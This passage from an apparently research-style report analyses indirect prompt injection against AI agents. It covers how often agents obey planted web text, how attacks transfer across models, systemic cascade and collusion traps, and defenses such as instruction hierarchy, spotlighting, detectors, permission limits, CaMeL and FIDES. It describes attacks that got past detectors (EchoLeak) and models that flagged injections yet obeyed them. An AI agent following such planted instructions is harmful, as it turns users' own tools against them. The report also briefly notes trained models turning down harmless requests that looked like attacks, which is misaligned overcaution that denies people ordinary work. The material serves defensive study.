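An agent may read a page many times, especially if it checks the page for changes. If each reading were an independent trial, the chance that the agent obeys at least once in k readings would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At an obedience rate of 0.6%, this gives 6% for ten readings and 45% for 100. At 4.2%, it gives 35% and 99%.

These figures overstate the risk if the same model gives the same answer each time. Such a model will ignore a page's instruction 100 times if it ignores it once, so the chance of obeying at least once stays at 0.6%. For models that vary their answers, the chance falls between 0.6% and the figures above. In the example with 18 artifacts, the chance that at least one of 100 readings succeeds is about 6%, because repetition makes no difference for the 17 artifacts that never work.

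A public competition provides a rough estimate of the correlation between the outcomes of repeated readings of the same attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models they had worked on before. On the three Claude models, 0.5% to 1.3% of the original attempts had succeeded, but at least half of the successful attacks that were rerun worked again. If each reading succeeds with probability p and the outcomes of two readings have correlation ρ, the chance that one succeeds given that the other did is p + ρ(1−p). With p this small, a repeat rate of 50% implies a correlation of about 0.5.

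That estimate is probably too high for agents on the open web. The reruns used the same conversation each time, while real agents reading the same page have different requests and histories in their contexts. The competition's failed attempts also included rough drafts that may have had little chance of working, which makes success look more dependent on the text than it is.

### Agents in use

Meta released Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. By 1 October, it had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). Later that month, Meta said Muse had more than 10 million users (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million.

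These counts measure different things. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports an estimate that only 30% of American users still used the app after seven days. For a page that stays online for one day, the N in the formula is the number of agents active that day, which may be a quarter of the number set up.

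OpenAI launched personal agents called dots on 29 September. On 2 December, it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending them to Plus subscribers worldwide and turning them on by default for Enterprise customers. Such announcements show how many people could use an agent but not how many actually use one.

The number of times agents read a shared artifact may grow faster than the number of agents, because an agent that works while its user is away can open many more pages than one that waits for questions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as always on and suggests using them to keep looking for apartments on several websites. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes its agent as proactive.

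Personal agents also have more permissions than a chatbot that only writes answers. According to Сизов, people connect Muse to their email and calendars and buy things through it. But an agent may still need the user's approval before it uses a permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot checks a shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request only after the user agrees.

Zuckerberg says Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within the next few years. If Muse grew from 10 million users to a billion and the three shares in the formula stayed the same, the expected number of affected agents would grow a hundredfold.

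### How many agents read the same page

The share of agents that read an artifact depends partly on how often they consult the same sources. *Synthetic Sources?* found that 25 domains received about 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. For each product, 72% to 88% of the cited domains received no more than two citations.

*Don't Measure Once* (2026) measures a similar imbalance with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every domain receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few receive nearly all of them. The coefficient averaged 0.72 across four AI search products and was highest for Google's AI Mode, at 0.78. Concentration can be even stronger within one company's products. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), a single domain supplied 28.6% of the citations in the Doubao app.

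*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines spread their citations slightly more evenly over domains than traditional ones did, so AI search did not create this concentration. People who switch from a search engine to an agent may therefore rely on no fewer sites than before, but their agent can act on what it reads.

All these figures are for whole domains, but an artifact is usually a single page. Wikipedia's large share of citations covers all its articles, and an instruction in one article reaches only agents whose users ask about that article's subject. One page is unlikely to reach 5% of all agents in general use. It could more easily reach 5% of the agents doing one kind of work, such as fixing errors in the same software library.

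Even agents that receive the same question may not find the same page. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated questions to AI search products and recorded their searches. Perplexity used the same search query in every run in 298 of 400 sets of repeated runs, but ChatGPT did so in only two. Pairs of ChatGPT runs that used the same query still cited different domains in 64% of comparisons.

### Mistakes that different systems share

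If every company's agents made different mistakes, one artifact would affect only some of them. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested how much the mistakes of commercial systems differ. They used an audit of services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which covered eleven datasets of text, images and speech, with three services per dataset. For each dataset, they counted the cases that all three services got wrong and compared that count with the number expected if the services' errors were independent.

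Multiplying three error rates gives the expected share of common failures if the services fail independently. The observed share was higher in every dataset, by a factor of at least three. One example from each kind of task shows the difference:

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
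| Recognizing emotions in faces (FER+) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging the sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Some cases may be harder for every system, which would produce common failures even if the companies shared nothing. Toups and colleagues did not correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for people. They easily labelled the failed examples they checked themselves. People can also fail on the same cases as each other, and in a separate comparison on skin images, dermatologists' outcomes were even more alike than those of the models.

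The services improved over the three-year audit but mostly kept failing on the cases they had all got wrong. When one service improved, cases that the other two had also got wrong made up 27% of those it could have fixed but only about 10% of those it did fix. If agents improve in the same way, they could obey injected instructions less often on average while the few artifacts that work on every company's agents continue to work.

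Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection also almost always chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

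These studies examined ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Multiple-choice questions also exaggerate agreement, because two models that guess at random among three wrong answers will pick the same one a third of the time. The studies make it unsafe to assume that agents from different companies fail independently, but only tests with injections can show whether one planted text works on several models.

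### Planted text that works on several models

Two large competitions provide such tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including direct and indirect injections.

The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Attacks found on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same company. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The organizers concluded that there was "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems."

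Dziemian and colleagues organized a later competition that covered only indirect injections. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent take a harmful action without revealing this to the user in its final answer.

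To measure transfer, the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, the most susceptible model. These rates are higher than in the competition because each of these attacks had already worked on at least one model.

How well an attack transferred depended strongly on which model it had already succeeded on. The 44 sampled attacks that had succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so a text that deceives the strongest model can endanger agents from many companies. Attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5. A text that deceives a weak model may therefore be harmless to agents that run on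 stronger ones.

The altered pictures and recordings described earlier mostly failed on models their makers had not designed them for. Plain text is more dangerous because it is more likely to work across models. If only a few texts work, but those few work on most models, outcomes will be highly correlated across agents, so many artifacts will be harmless and an occasional one will affect a large number of agents.

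The competitions don't show how often this happens on live sites. Participants in the later one could see the conversation their text would enter and knew which action to cause, while the author of a public page has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model before trying it on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can differ greatly. Of the selected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

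### Signals that make many agents act at once

In the payment example, each agent that follows the page's instructions adds one loss, regardless of when it reads the page. Other harms, such as the systemic traps described by Franklin and colleagues, arise only if many agents act at the same time. Several kinds of systemic trap rely on a signal that many agents can see.

In a congestion trap, the signal draws agents to the same limited resource. A page that seems valuable could attract so many agents at once that the site stops responding. In a cascade, the first agents' actions become a signal for the next. A false financial report might lead some trading agents to sell. The price would then fall, causing other agents to sell without having read the report. In tacit collusion, pricing agents for competing sellers use a public signal, such as a manipulated demand index, to raise prices together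 without exchanging messages.

One analogy for a cascade is the flash crash of 2010. A large automated sell order reached the American stock market, and high-speed trading programs rapidly passed the contracts among themselves. As buyers disappeared, the programs reacted to the same prices and volumes, which caused more trading and withdrawal faster than people could respond. The programs were not language models, and nobody had to plant an instruction in them. The crash shows how automated systems can amplify a shared signal, but it is not evidence of how likely AI agents are to do so.

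Correlation matters more for these traps than for theft. Suppose a price moves only if 300 of the 5,000 readers sell together. If the agents decide independently and 30 sell on average, the price will practically never move. In the example where one artifact in 18 affects about 530 agents, that artifact could move the price if the agents read it at nearly the same time. A page that agents visit over several months could collect many small payments without causing a sudden sale.

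Franklin and colleagues describe this class as more theoretical and expect it to emerge as agents become more numerous. They found only preliminary evidence and call for more research. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes the same category as probably the most dangerous. Both descriptions could be right, because a rare failure that involves thousands of agents may do more damage than frequent failures that involve one. So far, the evidence for such a failure among AI agents comes from analogies and simulations, including the simulated spread of pictures in *Agent Smith*.

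### Why exposure may grow more slowly than the number of agents

Doubling the number of agents doubles the expected number affected only if the three shares stay the same. Personalization could reduce the share that reads any one page. An agent that knows its user's city, budget and tastes will search for different things than another user's agent, so agents added for new users may read new sources. But this effect has limits. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites research on traditional search engines in which a few popular news outlets dominated the results whatever the user's identity or settings.

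Agents also use different tools, and the form in which a tool delivers a page affects whether the model receives an instruction and obeys it. If new agents come from many companies, fewer will share the same weakness. If most come from a few products such as Muse, the number of agents will rise much faster than the variety of models and tools they use.

Caching, in which a service keeps a copy of a page and gives it to later visitors, can reduce or increase exposure. If the service copied the page before the attacker changed it, thousands of agents may receive the harmless version. If it copied the page afterwards, they may receive the injected instruction even after the owner has deleted it. When a service instead stores a model's summary of the page, one model reads the page once and every agent receives the result. This pushes the correlation between agents' outcomes toward 1, though it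 doesn't necessarily lower the expected number of affected agents.

Quick removal could stop exposure from growing with the number of agents, because a larger audience finds a planted instruction sooner. In the summarization test by Khodayari and colleagues, closed models pointed out the instruction in about 25% of runs and obeyed it in 0.6%. Suppose that one in 100 users who receive such a warning reports the page, and that the site or search engine removes it immediately after the first report. On average, about 400 agents would read the page before its removal and two or three would obey, whether 100,000 agents existed or 100 million.

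In practice, removal is rarely that fast. Many of the instructions in the crawl had been online for at least a year, and site owners have no reason to remove text they planted themselves. A search engine could stop showing such a page, but only if somebody reported it. But long survival on little-visited sites doesn't show how quickly someone would notice an instruction on a page that thousands of agents read every day.

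## Training models to ignore planted instructions, and filtering them out

Model developers can lower the obedience rate more directly than any other term in the exposure formula. They can train a model to ignore instructions in fetched material, mark that material so that the model recognizes it as data, have a separate detector check it first, or do all three.

### Training a model to rank its sources

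In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI rank instructions by authority, with the developer's rules first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this order with two kinds of examples. In one, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. In the other, they added a conflicting instruction at a lower rank and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without it. For web pages and other tool results, they simplified the rule and had the model ignore every instruction. In Choi and colleagues' notation, where A is the planted passage, the training aims for

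LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T, U)).

In the earlier recipe example, the model receives the user's question about pans and a page that includes the planted sentence. It should give the same answer it would have given if the page had contained only the recipe.

The trained model was 63% better at keeping the developer's instructions secret. It also became over 30% more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around safety rules), although the training examples had not covered them. Ranking adds no processing time once the model is in use, but the model sometimes turned down or ignored harmless requests that looked like attacks.

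In *StruQ* (2024), by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, the developer's software puts the instruction in one field and the fetched text in a separate data field, divided by special markers. It also deletes any imitation of those markers from the fetched text. The researchers trained small open models on examples with a planted instruction in the data field, where the correct output was always the answer to the real instruction.

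StruQ shows the model only correct answers. Its successor, *SecAlign* (2024), also shows it the answer to avoid. Each training example consists of an input x with a planted instruction, a good answer y₊ that responds to the user and a bad answer y₋ that obeys the attacker. Training reduces the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] ),

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

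Both methods brought the success rate of more than a dozen handwritten attacks close to zero. Attacks that a computer had optimized against the model were harder to stop, but SecAlign kept their success rate below 15% on all five models tested. On one of these, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, StruQ lowered a general score for answer quality by 4.5%, while SecAlign left it unchanged. These models are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Only someone who can retrain a model can use either method, and whoever builds the agent must also sort its input into the right fields, because the model is trained to follow whatever is in the instruction field, even if the software has put a stranger's email there.

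### Marking fetched text as data

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three versions of spotlighting, a defense that needs no retraining. The software can place markers before and after the fetched text, insert a special symbol between its words, or convert all of it into another encoding. In each version, the developer's rules describe how to recognize the marked text and forbid the model from following instructions in it.

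Ye and colleagues found that a model can mistake a passage written like a user's message for one from the user, whatever its label. A symbol repeated every few characters has an advantage over markers at the edges of the text, because it marks the source throughout and the model doesn't have to rely on a label thousands of words earlier.

In Microsoft's tests on GPT models of the time, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on the models' ordinary work. It makes the input longer, which takes more time and money to process. Encoding is the most demanding version because the model has to decode the text as it reads. Weaker models made mistakes doing this, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable ones.

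Marking is designed for text, so it does nothing about a spoken instruction in a recording or a sentence printed in a picture unless the software first extracts the words. It also doesn't help against planted falsehoods, such as the invented product recall, because the attacker wants the model to treat them as information.

### Running a separate detector

A detector examines fetched material before the agent's model receives it. The agent's software splits each page into passages, and the detector, which may be a small classifier or another language model, scores how closely each one resembles an injection. If a score is above a threshold, the software can delete the passage, reject the page, warn the model or ask the user what to do.

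Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested a detector with 86 million parameters on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With the detector, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time instead of 17.6%, and the agents completed 47.0% of their ordinary tasks instead of 47.7%. By Meta's figures, the detector takes about 92 milliseconds to check a passage of 512 tokens on a data-center chip. A page of 10,000 tokens contains 20 such passages, so checking them one after another would take almost two seconds. Checking them in parallel is faster but requires more hardware.

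A lower detection threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages. Injections are rare on the web, about one page in 124,000 in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of injected pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 12.4 million pages, it would catch 95 of the 100 injected ones and raise about 124,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real. An agent that opens 50 pages a day would have a harmless one blocked every two days on average. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, about one alarm in 14 would be real. Agents that mostly read strangers' email may meet more injections, which would make a larger share of alarms real.

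Detectors also miss attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let an email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data without any action by the user. Copilot had a detector for planted instructions, but the researchers who discovered the flaw got their email past it.

A detector's position in an agent limits which attacks it can find. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming web pages can't catch a false entry that is already in the agent's memory. Chu also sorted published defenses by layer and by how quickly an attack takes effect. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defense, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those.

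Detecting an injection doesn't guarantee that the agent will ignore it. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, some models pointed out a planted instruction and followed it anyway, and DeepSeek-V3 often did the same when it reviewed medical manuscripts. Even after a model flags hidden instructions, they remain in its context and can influence the rest of its answer. A separate detector avoids this problem only if the software then removes the passage. If the software only adds a warning, the outcome still depends on the model. Counting detections therefore doesn't measure how often an agent takes harmful actions.

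### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks every time. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, for example, measured the model's resistance to "known prompt injection attacks". Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they compare two models fairly as long as neither has trained on the list. But they become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer showed differences. OpenAI trained its automated attacker partly for this reason.

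In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and revises the text after each failure. The difference is easy to express in symbols. Let s(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds. A fixed test with m attacks measures the average

(1/m) × [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₘ)],

while an adaptive attacker looks for the largest s(a) among all the texts they could write. The largest value can't be below the average, but it can be far above it. If 999 attacks in a list of 1,000 never work and one always does, the fixed test gives a success rate of 0.1%, and an attacker who finds the exception succeeds every time. Nor does a real search always find the best attack, so even a good adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

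In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many published defenses were far weaker against adaptive attacks than their original tests had suggested. Chhabra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adaptive attacks on eight defenses against indirect injection succeeded about half the time. A near-zero attack success rate in a paper that introduces a defense is therefore only preliminary evidence that the defense works, especially if its inventors chose the attacks.

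Attacks also succeed more often when they are repeated. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would be 38% and more than 99%. The lower measured rates suggest that nearly all attempts failed in some scenarios, while in others an attack succeeded within a few attempts.

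### What developers report for recent models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

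Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result but doesn't establish a rate of zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The result is still a large improvement on Opus 4.8. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had professional attackers test that model in 129 web environments kept out of its training. According to the article's headline, they hijacked the browser agent at a rate of 31% before safeguards engaged.

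On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. Figures from August show a similar gap for the previous generation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, resisted indirect attacks slightly better, with rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

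| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Several possible per scenario | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attacks | 2.87% |
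| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attacks | 3.77% |

These figures do not cover the newest flagship models. The system card for Anthropic's November models has a section on injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Rates for earlier versions can't be assumed to hold for these models, since even closely related models may differ, as OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models do.

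The evidence for Google's Gemini 4 is thinner and comes from a vendor. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark on which an attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists attacks well on other tests but is not immune. This result does not show how often Gemini 4 fails in ordinary use.

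Safeguards outside the model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without these safeguards, 8.0% of all attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An older set of safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. The improved set helped Sonnet 4.5 even more, lowering its rate from 13.8% to 1.9%.

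A customer doesn't necessarily get these safeguards with the model. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says the protections OpenAI relies on for GPT-5.6 run on OpenAI's own servers, so a company that builds its own agent has to supply equivalent protections. NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Ghostcommit experiment also found that one model behaved differently in different companies' tools.

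### Why the figures do not make a ranking

Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The Gray Swan figure for Opus 5 is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If p is the average chance of success per attempt, that figure must be at least p, since extra attempts can't hurt the attacker, and at most 15p. So 2.0% means that p is between 0.13% and 2.0%. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol is already an average over attacks. Converting both figures to the same unit still wouldn't make the attacks equally difficult.

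Each company also chooses its own attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, while Anthropic has used Gray Swan's tools and professional human testers. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so they can score well against it more easily than against an unfamiliar attacker. According to VentureBeat, some of Anthropic's tests let an attacking model learn across 200 attempts. A strong model can score worse than a weak one if its attacker is more persistent.

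A single model's score can also vary with the setting. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 in OpenAI's tests of connectors, which link it to outside services, but 0.910 on function calls, which let it operate tools. A company that reported only the first figure would appear to have solved the problem. Tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. One may count any sign that the model followed the attacker, while another requires a completed harmful action.

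Comparisons over time within one company can be misleading for a similar reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better resistance than Sonnet 4.6 had, "assessed, in part, using a new benchmark". Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but it makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones. Who or what runs a test can also affect its reliability. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find errors in the software that evaluated Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this, and it doesn't show that the results were wrong, but an independent tester would remove the doubt.

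A fair ranking requires the same tasks, attackers, number of attempts and definition of success for every model. Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5 came closer to this because it included competitors, and attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 92%. Dziemian and colleagues' competition also tested 13 models under common conditions. Both results are for 2025 models, and a company's rank may have changed with its next release.

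### One user and many readers

A failure rate of 2.87% may be acceptable for an individual. Someone whose agent meets one serious injection a year would expect an attack to succeed about once in 35 years. Across 100,000 such users, the same rate produces about 2,870 successful attacks a year, and the attacker gains from all of them. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore needs to consider how many agents might read one artifact as well as the failure rate.

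These successful attacks won't be spread evenly across artifacts, because agents that share a model tend to fail on the same ones. A shared detector strengthens this pattern, because a passage it misses once will probably get past it for every agent that relies on it. The success rate of the few most effective texts in a test, each tried on many agents with different requests, would therefore be more useful than the average.

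Broadcasting also makes the attacker's work harder. An attacker who concentrates on one company's assistant can try a text, look at the response and revise it. Someone who plants a text on a public page has to guess the user's request, the model, how the software will mark the page and which detector will check it. The rates for ten or 100 attempts therefore don't transfer directly to a single text that reaches many systems, because they measure repeated attempts against one system.

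This protects agents less when most of them are alike. An attacker can buy access to a popular assistant, test privately and publish only a text that works. That text can reach many people without being adapted to other systems, and it may also work on other models, as in the competitions.

Defenders can gain an advantage over time because a developer who learns of an injection can train the next model against it or update the detector for all users at once. An attacker can respond by changing the text of a web page, but can't change a PDF that thousands of people have already downloaded. Later versions of those people's agents may resist the instruction in the PDF even if earlier versions did not.

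## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Training and detectors make agents less likely to follow planted instructions, but neither can guarantee that an agent never will. Other defenses assume that an agent will sometimes follow one and restrict what it can do next. In the exposure formula, they lower a, the share of obedient agents that can carry out the instruction. They can also limit the damage each of those agents does.

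### Permissions, accounts and confirmation

Least privilege is the long-standing computer security rule that a program should get only the permissions its task requires. An agent that books restaurant tables needs to read the user's calendar and submit a booking, but it doesn't need access to the user's mailbox or bank card. If the developer leaves out the tools for email and payment, an instruction to use them has no effect, however persuasive.

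Giving an agent its own accounts applies the same idea to its identity. An agent signed in as its user can do whatever the user can, whereas one with its own email address and a prepaid card can lose only what they contain.

A sandbox limits which files and connections a program can reach, whatever the model outputs. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes several already available for agents. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, can run its tools in a separate container for each session, but users have to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation describes this sandboxing as "not a perfect security boundary".

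Developers can require confirmation for actions that are too useful to forbid but too risky to leave to the agent, as Amazon did for voice purchases. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor reads files without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers also have to decide which permissions are dangerous in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

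- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads untrusted messages, has access to private data and can send email could follow instructions in a spam message to collect private mail and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these three properties prevents this attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test mailbox with no private data, or send nothing until a person has approved the draft. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

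In Meta's example, a travel assistant needs web pages and the user's personal details, so its actions are restricted. It asks the user to confirm every reservation or deposit, and it opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, it can read the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

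The rule is easy to apply, but it leaves gaps. It treats a new session as a fresh start, although an agent with long-term memory may carry over planted text from an earlier one. An agent with no private data can still post spam if it reads untrusted pages and can write to websites. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. It also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

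### Booking a table with CaMeL

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, whereas CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), checks each action separately. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

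Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at a restaurant on Friday, at the time its page gives for the start of dinner, and to send that time to a friend, Ana. The planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the page. It writes a short program:

1. Fetch the restaurant's page.
2. Ask the reading model when dinner starts on Friday, and accept only a time as the answer.
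3. Book a table for four at this restaurant on Friday at that time.
4. Send Ana the time.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the page and gives it to the reading model, which has no tools. If the page contains a sentence asking AI assistants to book for twelve people, the reading model may try to obey, but it can return only a time. The interpreter stores that time under a name, and the planning model never sees the page's text, so the planted sentence can't add a step to the program.

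The interpreter also tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. The number four and Ana's name come from the user, and the time comes from the page. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks these tags and allows or refuses the call. A sensible rule for bookings would accept a time from the page but require the number of guests to come from the user.

Tags are necessary because a fixed program can still handle bad values. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send a guest's dietary notes to the contact address on the page. The program would be exactly what the user wanted, but an attacker who had changed the address could receive the notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis, likewise finds that an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but private notes can still end up in a message the plan sends.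 With tags, the interpreter blocks that message.

### How tags combine, and what FIDES does differently

Agents constantly make new values out of old ones, for instance by summarizing two documents together. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rule for such cases. If the agent makes z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

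readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana and Ben may read one note and Ana and Carla may read another, only Ana may read a summary of both. The software allows a message only if every recipient may read the information in it.

FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses these tags. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software replaces it with a name that the planner can pass to other tools without reading the text. The planner can also read the text, but the software then treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted and refuses consequential actions such as payments.

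FIDES can relax this rule when the planner needs only a small piece of information. To find out whether the restaurant is open on Friday, the planner can have a model without tools read the page and return only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to contain a new instruction, so a developer may decide to let the agent act on it.

### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

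Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo*, the benchmark Meta used for its detector. The original version contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o in all four of AgentDojo's simulated settings. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

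| Design | Settings | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | All four | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with tags and rules | All four | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES without rules | All four | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | All four | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL without rules | Banking | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with rules | Banking | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori with rules | Banking | 75% | 2 of 432 |

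The completion rates for the first four rows are averages over the four settings. The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had misjudged. The banking results have wide margins of error because they come from only 16 tasks, each run three times.

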